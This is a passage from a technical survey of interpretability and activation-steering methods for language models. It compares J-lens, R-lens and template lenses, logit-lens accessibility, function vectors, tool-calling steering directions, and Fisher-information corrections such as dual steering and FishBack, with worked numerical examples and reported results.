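The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can register "blackmail" only as "black", and it has no vector for most names. The template lens from the previous section avoids this problem because it has one vector for each whole word. Swapping its vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not. Across 112 swaps, the J-lens did much worse on multi-token concepts than on single-token ones, while the template lens did about equally well on both.

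The template lens's probe-like formula has a close mathematical link to the averaged gradient. If hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma_h$, a result called Stein's lemma says that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla s(h)\right] = \Sigma_h^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(h, s(h)\right).$$

Let $s$ be the probability that the model outputs a certain word next. The right-hand side then points along $\Sigma_h^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the average state before that word minus the average state before other words. This is the Fisher discriminant direction for predicting the model's own next word, so under these assumptions, averaging gradients and fitting a probe give the same direction.

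Neither assumption holds exactly, because the J-lens averages gradients of scores rather than probabilities, and hidden states are not Gaussian. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) uses the same lemma to describe the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of later final states. In its experiments on Qwen3-8B, the approximation got worse towards the early layers. Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian argument because a few entries of real hidden states are far larger than the rest.

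Even so, the two directions steered about equally well on single-token concepts. Template swaps did modestly better than J-lens swaps on one set of multi-step questions and modestly worse on another. The template direction resembles a probe, and its labels may explain why it did so well when the probe directions Sadeghi and Becker tested were often weak. Its labels are words the model is about to say, while theirs described a property of the text, such as whether a review was favourable.

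### Can the lens work in early layers?

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether early layers lack content the model could put into words or the averaged Jacobian misses it. Yan and colleagues propose, among other fixes, averaging over fewer positions. A small share of positions accounts for most of the Jacobian's total size, and using only the top 10% to 20% improved the readouts significantly.

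*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, August 2026) proposes a different repair, based on the idea that errors build up as the gradient passes down through the layers. The R-lens averages over prompts in the same way but changes the backward pass, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. It treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, as some methods in the previous section do. In the gated feed-forward units, it also holds the nonlinear factor constant and divides the credit equally between the gate and the content. It leaves the attention step unchanged.

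For example, the unit $\mathrm{swish}(a)\,b$ outputs 1.76 at $a=2$ and $b=1$, where its ordinary slopes are 1.09 for $a$ and 1.76 for $b$. Multiplying each input by its slope and adding the results gives 3.94, more than twice the output. The R-lens replaces the slopes with 0.44 and 0.88, so the sum equals the output. Without this correction, the excess can grow from layer to layer.

The R-lens ranked intermediate concepts among its top ten tokens more often than the J-lens did in every model except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, a type that runs only part of its network for each token. The gain was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. For a question about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens but only at layer 14 with the J-lens. In nearly all models, removing R-lens directions from the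 hidden states also reduced accuracy on 30 multi-step questions much more than removing J-lens directions did. At least some of the noise in early layers therefore comes from the J-lens rather than the model.

The R-lens has a theoretical disadvantage for steering because its vectors are no longer true gradients, so a small push along one may not be the most efficient way to raise the token's score. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda tested the directions by reading and removing them, which leaves open whether adding them in early layers steers better than adding J-lens vectors.

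## When does a direction line up with what the model decodes?

Researchers use "alignment" for two properties of a steering direction $v$. Raw alignment is the angle between $v$ and rows of the unembedding matrix or their differences, measured, for example, by the cosine between $v$ and $w_a - w_b$, where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows for tokens $a$ and $b$. Alignment with decoding is how much a push along $v$ raises the intended tokens after the remaining layers have acted. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the output gradient of the logit difference is $J^\top(w_a - w_b)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the remaining layers. For a small push, alignment with decoding therefore depends on the angle between $v$ and this gradient. After the last layer, $J = I$, so the two properties coincide. At earlier layers they can differ, even in sign.

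In the earlier example, the upper layers swap a state's two entries and double one of them. The gradient $(-2,1)$ has a cosine of $-0.95$ with the row difference $(1,-1)$, yet adding the gradient to the state raises the logit difference by 5. The direction $(-1,-1)$ is perpendicular to the row difference and still raises the logit difference by 1.

Raw cosines also need a baseline. Two random directions with $d$ entries have an average absolute cosine of about $0.8/\sqrt d$, or 0.0125 for $d = 4{,}096$. A cosine of 0.2 is far above that, but it means only 4% of the vector's squared length lies along the row.

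J-lens vectors, which average the gradient over many prompts, give a quick estimate of how well a direction lines up with what the model decodes. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, ranks tokens by the dot product between a direction and each token's J-lens vector.

### Can the logit lens predict where steering works?

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposed a measure called linear accessibility, the share of a concept's prompts for which the logit lens at a given layer ranks the correct next token first in the whole vocabulary. To find information that the logit lens misses, Billa also trained a small neural network at each layer to correct the hidden state before the final normalisation and $W_U$. The gap between the accuracies with and without this correction shows how much the layer encodes in a form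 that $W_U$ cannot decode directly.

In Gemma 2 2B, Billa tested arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. Accessibility was zero for all five up to layer 15 of 26 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The trained network produced some answers from much earlier layers, completing 91% of sequences correctly from the state at layer 5. For geography, it reached 100%, while the logit lens never exceeded 28%.

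Billa then steered towards one answer in each set, such as "Spanish" for geography, using the mean difference between prompts with that answer and the other prompts. Across the layers, accessibility had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with the rise in the answer's probability. Part of this correlation arises because both increase with depth. After Billa controlled for the layer, the correlation over all five sets fell to 0.51, and the geography correlation was no longer statistically significant.

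Accessibility also helps predict which concepts a mean difference can steer. Across 24 two-way concepts, such as Europe versus Asia and metal versus wood, a concept's highest accessibility correlated with its strongest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Many of the concepts scored near zero on both, which inflates these figures. Among the 9 to 14 concepts per model with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. With so few concepts, the measure looks more reliable for ruling concepts out than for ranking the rest.

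Probe accuracy was a poor guide to which layer to steer. Logistic regression classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including the first. At the layer where the probe for sequences was most accurate, steering raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. Layers picked using the tuned lens were also worse for steering than those picked using the logit lens on four of the five sets, even though the tuned lens could decode answers at earlier layers.

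Billa explains the result by applying the final normalisation and $W_U$ to the steering vector. If the intended token ranks high in that projection, adding the vector should promote it. Accessibility alone is not enough for steering to work. For example, the distinction between even and odd numbers had an accessibility of 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01, because "odd" ranked below 13,000th in the projected vector.

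This explanation assumes the remaining layers do nothing, which is most reasonable near the output, where Billa's vectors worked. In one test, adding a vector for Paris at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris", while adding the corresponding vector at layer 13 changed nothing.

### Vectors that steer without decoding to the answer

Function vectors are the main counterexample. A function vector is the average hidden state at the end of prompts containing worked examples of a task, minus the average for prompts without examples. Adding it can make a model perform the task without examples in the prompt. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming capitals and forming plurals, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

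Nadaf counted steering as successful if more than 10% of the answers were right, and the logit lens as successful if, at its best layer, it placed the correct token in the top ten for more than 10% of prompts. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both methods succeeded in 58, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one. On the capitals task with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, adding a function vector at layer 4 produced 88% correct answers, while the lens placed the right capital in its top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts.

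This contrast is weaker than it looks. The lens was applied to unsteered states, and it scored best on capitals at layer 32, the last layer, where its output should match the model's own prediction. The low score therefore mainly shows that the model was not going to name the capital next until the vector specified the task. The scoring also differed, since a steered answer could appear anywhere in the first five tokens, but the lens was scored only on the first. A similar problem affects the task of naming a word's first letter, which accounts for three of the ten cases, because any output that repeated the word would contain the right letter and count as correct.

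A better decoder, a small network trained on the unsteered states, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Nadaf accepted a result only if the network clearly beat an identical one trained on shuffled labels. This check mattered for object colours, where the network seemed accurate only because a few colours are so common. A simplified tuned lens, which could rescale and shift each entry but not mix entries, made almost no difference.

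Projecting the function vectors themselves through $W_U$ gives stronger evidence. Even vectors with over 90% steering accuracy gave incoherent lists of tokens, and on average only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 were correct answers. This makes sense because a vector for capitals has to produce "Paris" in one prompt and "Tokyo" in another, so it can't point along either token's row. Its raw alignment with the answer is low, and later layers turn it into the right word.

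The two studies disagree mostly because they steer towards different things. Each of Billa's vectors pushes towards one fixed answer, so it eventually has to raise that token's logit. A function vector supplies an instruction that later layers carry out, which would also explain why it often works best at layers 2 to 8, long before the answer becomes readable. Low accessibility is therefore a warning only about steering towards a particular word with a mean difference.

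### Which part of a tool-calling direction does the work?

With tool calling, researchers can test both kinds of alignment on the same direction. A model calls a tool, such as a weather service, by writing its name, so the intended token is clear. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states from two example requests for each tool. To steer from one tool to another, they added the difference between the two tools' averages to the hidden state at the last prompt token.

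The "output direction" is the effective unembedding row for the first token of the target tool's name minus the row for the first token of the original tool's name. At the last layer of instruction-tuned models, the average cosine between these steering directions and the output direction was 0.12 to 0.24, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. The figure depends on which rows are used, and for Gemma 3 4B it was 0.12 with effective rows and 0.19 with plain ones.

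To find out which component mattered, Wu and colleagues removed the part of each steering direction along the output direction and rescaled the remainder to the original length. They also tested the output direction alone. The table shows how many of 210 pairs of tools each direction switched when every tool's name began with a different token. Random directions switched at most two pairs.

| Model | Layer | Cosine with output direction | Full steering direction | Output part removed | Output direction alone |
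|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 | 0.05 | 108 | 101 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 (last) | 0.13 | 187 | 1 | 210 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 24 | 0.10 | 123 | 103 | 69 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 35 (last) | 0.25 | 188 | 2 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 0.02 | 63 | 60 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 (last) | 0.21 | 165 | 1 | 210 |

At the last layer, the small part along the output direction produces nearly the whole effect. At the middle layers, the remainder produces most of the effect, although it is perpendicular to the output direction. The remainder does not work by promoting the name through another tool's row either, since 92% to 100% of the switches at the middle layers remained when the researchers removed the parts along the rows for all 15 tools.

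The advantage over the output direction covers only a few layers. The table shows the middle layers where the gap was largest, and in Gemma the output direction was ahead by layer 23, with 203 switches to 170. The output direction is also computed only from rows of $W_U$ and the final normalisation's gains, so it ignores the layers above the one being steered. A true output gradient at layer 20 would be $J^\top$ times the row difference, and it might contain much of the remainder that made the mean difference effective. The experiment therefore shows the limits of using unembedding rows directly at middle layers, but it does not test the true gradient.

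### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Alignment with decoding also varies between prompts, because both the Jacobian and the model's predictions do. Shafran and Geva split the effect of a small push into three factors. Let $r$ be a vector with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token, so that $r\cdot p$ is the concept's total probability. The change in that probability is

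$$r\cdot\Delta p \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(J_h v)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\,J_h v)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

Here $J_h$ maps a change in the hidden state to a change in the logits, and $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. The formula follows from the softmax, under which a token gains probability in proportion to its current probability and to how much its logit change exceeds the weighted average change. Summing these gains over the concept's tokens gives a covariance, which is the product of the two standard deviations and the correlation.

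In the example from the start, "sleeps", "jumps" and "idea" have probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A push that raises only the logit of "jumps", by 0.1, has a capacity of 0.032, a responsiveness of 0.32 and an alignment of 1, so the probability of "jumps" rises by about 0.010. If the push also raises the logit of "sleeps", the main competitor, by 0.1, the alignment falls to 0.08 and the probability of "jumps" rises by only 0.0005, even though the logit of "jumps" rises just as much as before.

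Shafran and Geva give a realistic example with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They pushed the hidden state along a mean difference for green, at one position at a time, and calculated the effect on the probability of "green" as the next word. Responsiveness is the same for every push because the prediction is always made at the end of the prompt. The final position has the highest capacity, but its alignment is only 0.14. At the word "green", seven positions earlier, alignment is 0.88, or 6.3 times as high. This outweighs the lower capacity there, so a push at "green" has 3.2 times the effect of one at the final position.

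### How much changes between contexts?

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found that only a few directions have much capacity. From the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of a matrix that measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction, they calculated an effective number of directions:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

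This number equals $d$ if every direction matters equally and 1 if only one matters. The median ranged from 23 in Qwen to 47 in Llama, about 1% of the hidden state's dimensions, and the directions differed from context to context. Mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions, while linear probes had only 38% more. This helps explain why probes often steer weakly, and Shafran and Geva used it to design probes that steer better.

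Responsiveness depends only on the concept's current probability $P$, since $\sigma_p(r) = \sqrt{P(1-P)}$. It is 0.5 when $P$ is 0.5, 0.1 when $P$ is 0.01 and 0.01 when $P$ is 0.0001. In the experiments, while the text stayed fluent, the 2.5% of tokens that were most likely before steering received about 94.5% of the probability that steering added. Random directions followed the same pattern, so the context seems to limit which tokens steering can make more likely, regardless of the vector.

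According to the formula, responsiveness is close to its maximum at a probability of 0.4. This also casts doubt on Billa's explanation for a weak steering effect for gender, which was that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4 and so had little room for improvement. The effect may not have been weak, since Billa reports it as 0.012 in one place and 0.151 in another.

For each concept, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction with the highest possible alignment at each of many positions in eight neutral texts. In early layers, a concept's best directions in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. They became more similar in later layers, but in most models their average cosine stayed below 0.2. A direction used in another context had less than 10% of the alignment of that context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

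The researchers then used fixed mean differences to steer in 16,000 passages of web text. They compared pushes that ranked in the top and bottom quarters on each factor. Compared with pushes where all three factors were high, the concept gained 84% less probability when only capacity was low and 95% less when only responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept instead.

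The factors also help with longer text. At each generated token, the researchers steered only the quarter of positions where the formula predicted the largest effect. This raised a combined score for concept expression and fluency by 44% on average, compared with steering the same number of random positions. The formula describes very small pushes, but here it still ranked positions usefully when the pushes were strong enough to change the text.

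### Why do fixed directions still work?

A fixed direction can steer well even if the best direction depends heavily on context. Averaged gradients steered reliably in nearly all of Murphy and Brostow's models, and Nadaf's function vectors still worked when the wording changed. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a vector for plurals gave 85% correct answers with the prompt format it came from and 89% with other formats.

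Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. They froze language models and trained one fixed vector per layer to imitate a copy of the model improved by reinforcement learning. On most tasks, these vectors recovered over 85% of the improvement, but the gradients from individual tokens during training were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.019 in the lower and middle layers.

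Gradients with such small pairwise cosines can still share a useful common direction. If many unit-length gradients have an average pairwise cosine of $c$, their mean has a length of about $\sqrt c$, which is also its average cosine with the individual gradients. For $c = 0.019$, $\sqrt c$ is 0.14, so a fixed push along the mean would have, on average, 14% of the first-order effect of an equally long push along each token's own gradient. For $c = 0.2$, it would have 45%. A longer push, or one repeated at every position, can make up much of the difference.

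In Cai and colleagues' experiments, fixed vectors worked worst near the output, even though the gradients agreed more there, with the average cosine rising to about 0.14. Performance improved when the vector's strength could vary with each token's hidden state, but not when the researchers added the same number of parameters without letting the strength vary. They suggest that a vector added late has too few nonlinear layers above it to have different effects in different contexts. The success of function vectors in early layers fits this explanation.

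Part of the conflict may come from how Shafran and Geva define the best direction. It is not the gradient $g$ of the concept's probability but

$$v^* \propto (G_h + \lambda I)^{-1} g,$$

where $G_h$ is the sensitivity matrix from the previous calculation and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The inverse gives extra weight to directions that barely affect the output, and these may vary more between contexts than the gradient does.

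Suppose that two contexts share $G_h = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$ and have gradients $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, whose cosine is 0.98. If we ignore $\lambda$, the best directions are $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$, whose cosine is $-0.98$. Each best direction has zero alignment in the other context. Each gradient reaches 71% of the best possible alignment in its own context and 70% in the other. Gradients can therefore transfer well between contexts even when the best directions do not.

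The experiments also measure success differently. Shafran and Geva measured the change in a concept's probability, so a word that started at one in a million and became a hundred times more likely would still show only a small change. Murphy and Brostow only ranked the intended word against other candidates, which largely removes the effect of low responsiveness. Their very long pushes could also override much of the context.

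The contexts also differ. Shafran and Geva used arbitrary positions in web text, where a concept may not fit naturally in the next few words. The tool-calling prompts all stopped just before a tool name, and Nadaf used differently worded prompts that called for the same kind of answer. A fixed direction is more likely to work when the model is about to produce the same type of token in every context. Repeating the transfer test with averaged gradients on both kinds of prompt would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of direction and how much from the context.

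## Is the gradient the best direction to move in?

The gradient $q$ of a score predicts how much any small push $\delta$ will change it, namely by $q\cdot\delta$. That alone doesn't settle which push to make. Doubling a push doubles its predicted effect, so we can only look for the best push among those of equal size, and someone has to decide how to measure size. If the size is $\sqrt{\delta^\top M\,\delta}$ for some positive definite matrix $M$, the best push points along

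$$\delta \propto M^{-1}q.$$

Plain gradient steering uses ordinary Euclidean length, which means $M = I$ and a push along $q$ itself.

Euclidean length depends on the units in which the model stores its hidden state, so the direction of the gradient does too. Suppose the score is $h_1 + h_2$, with gradient $(1,1)$. If we store the first entry in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times bigger. Once we adjust the weights to match, the model makes the same predictions, but the gradient is $(0.1, 1)$. In the original units, a push along this gradient is $(0.01, 1)$, which barely changes the first entry, whereas the original gradient changed both entries equally.

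The gradient behaves this way because, like a probe's weights, it is a vector for scoring hidden states. Adding it to a hidden state to steer the model is only safe if Euclidean length is the right measure of the size of the change.

### Directions for reading and for intervening

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how the direction for reading a concept differs from the direction for steering it at the final layer. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". If the differences between the paired rows of $W_U$ all point the same way, their common direction is the concept's reading direction. Up to a scale factor, its dot product with the final state gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", and the direction is also the output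 gradient of that logit difference. Unlike a trained probe, it doesn't pick up correlations from a probe's training data. For example, if the French texts in that data were mostly about men, a probe for gender might partly detect French.

An intervening direction has to raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as capitalisation. The reading direction may fail at this. Take a vocabulary of four words with the rows

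$$\text{king } (0,0), \quad \text{queen } (1,0), \quad \text{King } (1,1), \quad \text{Queen } (2,1).$$

The reading direction is $(1,0)$ for gender and $(1,1)$ for capitalisation. Adding $(1,0)$ to the state raises the logits of both "queen" and "King" by 1 relative to "king". Adding $(1,-1)$ raises "queen" by the same amount but doesn't change the logit of "King" relative to "king".

Finding such a direction by hand would mean listing every other concept. Park, Choe and Veitch avoid this by assuming that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary: learning that a randomly chosen word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the rows of $W_U$, with every token counted equally. The intervening direction for a reading direction $g$ is then $C^{-1}g$. In the four-word example,

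$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4\\-4\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the direction we found above. The product $g^\top C^{-1} g'$ is the causal inner product. It is zero for concepts that can vary independently, so it treats them as perpendicular. The assumption does not single out one matrix, and the researchers chose $C^{-1}$ from a family with $d$ free parameters because it is simple.

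They tested the idea on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, 26 of which had a consistent reading direction. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats". To test steering, they used 15 sentence openings that the model was likely to continue with "king". Adding the intervening direction for gender raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed the log-odds of "King" over "king". After "Long live the", the strongest intervention made "queen" the most likely word and removed "king" from the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became "woman".

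How much the correction matters depends on the model. In LLaMA-2, most independent concepts were already nearly perpendicular under the ordinary Euclidean inner product, but the contrast between common and rare words overlapped with many others before the correction. In Gemma 2B, the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings, while the Euclidean one did not. *When Language Representations Interact* extends the analysis to 28 pairs of languages in three models and finds that language concepts are largely separable under the causal inner product.

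*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes this kind of evidence, arguing that in a space with thousands of dimensions, near-perpendicular directions turn up almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. The objection also weakens the steering test. The change in the log-odds of "King" over "king" is the dot product of the push with a row difference, so most pushes unrelated to capitalisation would leave it almost unchanged. The rise of "queen" needs a different explanation, but the plain row difference would raise it too. The test used only the corrected direction; steering with both and comparing the side effects would show whether the correction helps.

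Defining concepts by word pairs also limits which concepts the method covers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't naturally extend to features such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious opposite.

### Measuring a push by what it does to the predictions

The matrix $C$ gives the same weight to every token in the vocabulary, whatever the prompt. A push affects the output mainly through the tokens that are likely at that moment, which suggests weighting the rows by the model's current probabilities:

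$$H = \sum_i p_i\,(w_i - \bar w)(w_i - \bar w)^\top, \qquad \bar w = \sum_i p_i\,w_i.$$

This is the softmax Fisher information. A push $\delta$ at the final normalised state changes the logit of token $i$ by $w_i\cdot\delta$. The variance of these changes, weighted by probability, is $\delta^\top H\,\delta$, and for small pushes

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

With this measure of size, pushing along $H^{-1}\beta$ is the most efficient way to raise a score with gradient $\beta$. This direction depends on the probabilities, which change with the prompt and during steering.

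*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) builds a steering method on this matrix. It describes each prediction by its average row $\bar w$ instead of by the state that produced it. The method, dual steering, adds a multiple of a probe direction $\beta$ to $\bar w$, then looks for the state that would give the new average. Varying the multiple traces a path of states. The paper proves that, among all states with a given probe score, the one whose predictions differ least from the original in KL divergence lies on this path.

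The three-token model from earlier shows the difference. Its rows are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and at the state $(1,2)$ the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the average row is about $(0.76, 0.91)$. To favour the first token over the second, dual steering adds a multiple of the row difference $(1,-1)$ to this average. With a multiple of 0.1, the new average is $(0.86, 0.81)$, and the only probabilities that produce it are 0.19, 0.14 and 0.67. The first token gains exactly what the second loses, and the third is unchanged. The state moves to about $(1.53, 1.25)$. A plain gradient push that reaches the same odds between the first two tokens ends at $(1.64, 1.36)$ and raises the third token from 0.67 to 0.69, even though that token isn't part of the choice.

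A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so dual steering usually can't prevent all leakage. Park, Nief and colleagues proved that dual steering minimises the change in off-target predictions if the probe determines the concept's probability exactly and the predictions split into one factor for the concept and another for everything else. The first condition failed in their experiments, where steered states usually had a lower concept probability than natural states with the same probe score.

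There is also a practical obstacle. If a model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", the matrix $H$ records almost no variation between male and female words, and it has no usable inverse in that direction. The researchers therefore add a small constant to its diagonal and take many short steps, recomputing $H$ each time:

$$(H + \alpha I)\,v = \beta.$$

When the predictions are this concentrated, the early steps mostly spread the probability over more tokens. Female words then become likely enough that $H$ reflects the contrast.

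Computing and inverting $H$ directly takes on the order of $kd^2 + d^3$ operations per step, for $k$ tokens and $d$ dimensions. Keeping only the 20,000 most likely tokens and solving the equation approximately in 20 iterations takes on the order of $20 \times 20{,}000 \times d$ operations. For the sizes the researchers quote, a vocabulary of 262,000 and about 2,000 dimensions, the approximation takes less than a thousandth as many operations. The method needs no backward pass because it operates at the final layer.

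The tests of dual steering used Gemma 3 4B, with changes of verb form and from English to French, and MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images to captions. In one example, the text ended with "to build and", and the aim was to turn the next verb into its third-person form. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Adding the probe direction to the state eventually did the same, but partway through, much of the probability went to unrelated words such as "to". Dual steering generally preserved the off-target predictions better, both in KL divergence and in the ranking of the likely words.

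The advantage was smaller when the vector was a mean difference between final states. Adding that vector directly to the state kept off-target divergence low for several concepts, although the ranking of other words could still shift. A difference between two states is already a change in state and needs no conversion, which may partly explain why mean differences steer better than probes in other experiments.

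### Carrying the correction back to earlier layers

Most steering takes place well before the final layer. FishBack, from Wang and colleagues, extends the correction there. With $J$ as the Jacobian from the steered layer to the final state, the gradient of the concept score and the matrix that measures the disturbance become

$$q = J^\top\beta, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

This $G$ is the sensitivity matrix that Shafran and Geva used to measure capacity. The push that changes the concept score by $\rho$ with the least disturbance $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$ is

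$$\delta^* = \frac{\rho\; G^{-1}q}{q^\top G^{-1} q}.$$

For example, let $q = (1,1)$ and $G = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, so both entries raise the score equally but the first disturbs the predictions four times as much. To raise the score by 1, a plain gradient step is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its cost is

$$\tfrac12\,(4\times 0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.625.$$

The corrected step uses $G^{-1}q = (0.25, 1)$, scaled to $(0.2, 0.8)$, and costs

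$$\tfrac12\,(4\times 0.2^2 + 0.8^2) = 0.40.$$

Both steps achieve the same concept change, but the plain step disturbs the predictions 1.56 times as much. It is shorter, though, with a length of 0.71 against 0.82, so it is the better choice if we want to limit Euclidean length.

Within this approximation, the corrected step never has a larger penalty than the plain one. The two steps are the same when $q$ is an eigenvector of $G$, as it would be here if only one entry affected the score. If the largest eigenvalue of $G$ is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the plain step's penalty can be at most $(1+\kappa)^2/4\kappa$ times as large. For $\kappa = 4$, that is 1.56, so the example is the worst case for that $\kappa$. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues measured values of $\kappa$ around $10^7$ to $10^8$, which would allow the correction to reduce the penalty more than a millionfold. Only an experiment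 can show how much of that reduction is achievable in practice.

### What FishBack's experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They used GPT-2 Small, where they could compute every quantity exactly, and Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, where they approximated $G$ by its 50 strongest directions. They took prompts from web text and kept only positions where the three most likely next tokens were all relevant verb forms with a combined probability of at least 0.7. They then used 50 of these positions per concept for GPT-2 and Llama and 100 for Qwen.

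The researchers used each method to raise the new form's share of the probability to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They found the exact strength needed to reach each target, so that no method would seem less disruptive merely because it steered less. They then measured the KL divergence over all tokens outside the verb pairs, with the probabilities of those tokens rescaled to add up to one.

They adjusted $G^{-1}q$ before applying it, because its component along $q$ can be so small that reaching the target would take an enormous step. They fixed the cosine between the applied direction and $q$ at 0.3 for GPT-2 and 0.5 for the larger models, and used the part of $G^{-1}q$ perpendicular to $q$ for the rest. The plain gradient run omitted that perpendicular part and was otherwise the same.

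The table gives each method's median off-target change as a multiple of FishBack's. The percentage is the share of cases in which FishBack disturbed the predictions less. ITI (inference-time intervention) is a probe-based method.

| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small, layers 3–11 | Llama 3 8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3 8B, layers 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pulled-back gradient | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
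| Mean difference | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| Best of five existing methods, chosen per case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The correction clearly helps, though far less than the theoretical maximum, and not in every case. In Llama, the plain gradient did better in 30% of cases. The figures also leave out every case in which either method missed a target, so the rows cover different sets of cases and are only roughly comparable. This matters most for Qwen, where the plain gradient reached 36% of the targets at layer 6 and 23% at layer 18, while FishBack reached 75% and 68%. The 2.45 figure therefore describes a minority of cases, but the missed targets also count against the plain gradient in that model.

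The final layer's matrix $H$ gives the right correction for the final state, but it isn't a safe shortcut at an earlier layer without the Jacobians around it. When Wang and colleagues used it alone at the steered layer, it caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much off-target change as FishBack in GPT-2, depending on the layer, and 1.41 to 3.56 times as much in Qwen. The differences in Llama weren't statistically significant. At the early and middle layers of the two larger models, $H$ barely changed the gradient's direction (the cosine between the original and the result was about 0.95). In GPT-2, it turned the gradient further but did worse than no correction at three of the four layers.

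### Where the correction stops helping

The advantage over the plain gradient was mostly no longer significant about three-quarters of the way up the two larger models. Across all methods and verb forms, only 1 of 18 comparisons was significant at layer 24 of Llama and 2 of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen. In GPT-2, however, all 18 comparisons were significant at layer 11 of 12.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the eigenvalues of $G$ becoming more even in later layers, which leaves less to correct. This explanation fits Qwen, where $\kappa$ fell from about 120,000 at layer 6 to 2,900 at layer 27. It fits Llama less well, because $\kappa$ was almost the same at layer 16 (4,000) as at layer 24 (3,900), yet 10 of the 18 comparisons were significant at layer 16. How the concept's gradient is spread over the eigenvectors may matter more. In the late layers of both models, a measure of this spread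 predicted fairly well which cases still benefited, with rank correlations of 0.50 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen.

The test is also weaker evidence about label-free steering than it appears from the formulas. Wang and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from data, as a mean difference between final states, instead of using a difference between rows of $W_U$. The "plain gradient" in the table is therefore the gradient of a fitted score, and the method as tested needs examples of both verb forms. The derivation also allows $\beta = w_{\text{runs}} - w_{\text{run}}$, which would give the ordinary output gradient for that pair, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

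All three concepts are grammatical, and they suit the method unusually well because each has many clean word pairs and the prompts stop just before the model predicts a verb form. Honesty and flattery have no such list of pairs, so it would be hard to decide which changes in the predictions are off-target. The corrected direction is also specific to one prompt and position. The Llama experiment averaged about 86 seconds of GPU time per case, which is acceptable for studying a single prediction but not for steering a long text token by token.

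### Distance along natural hidden states

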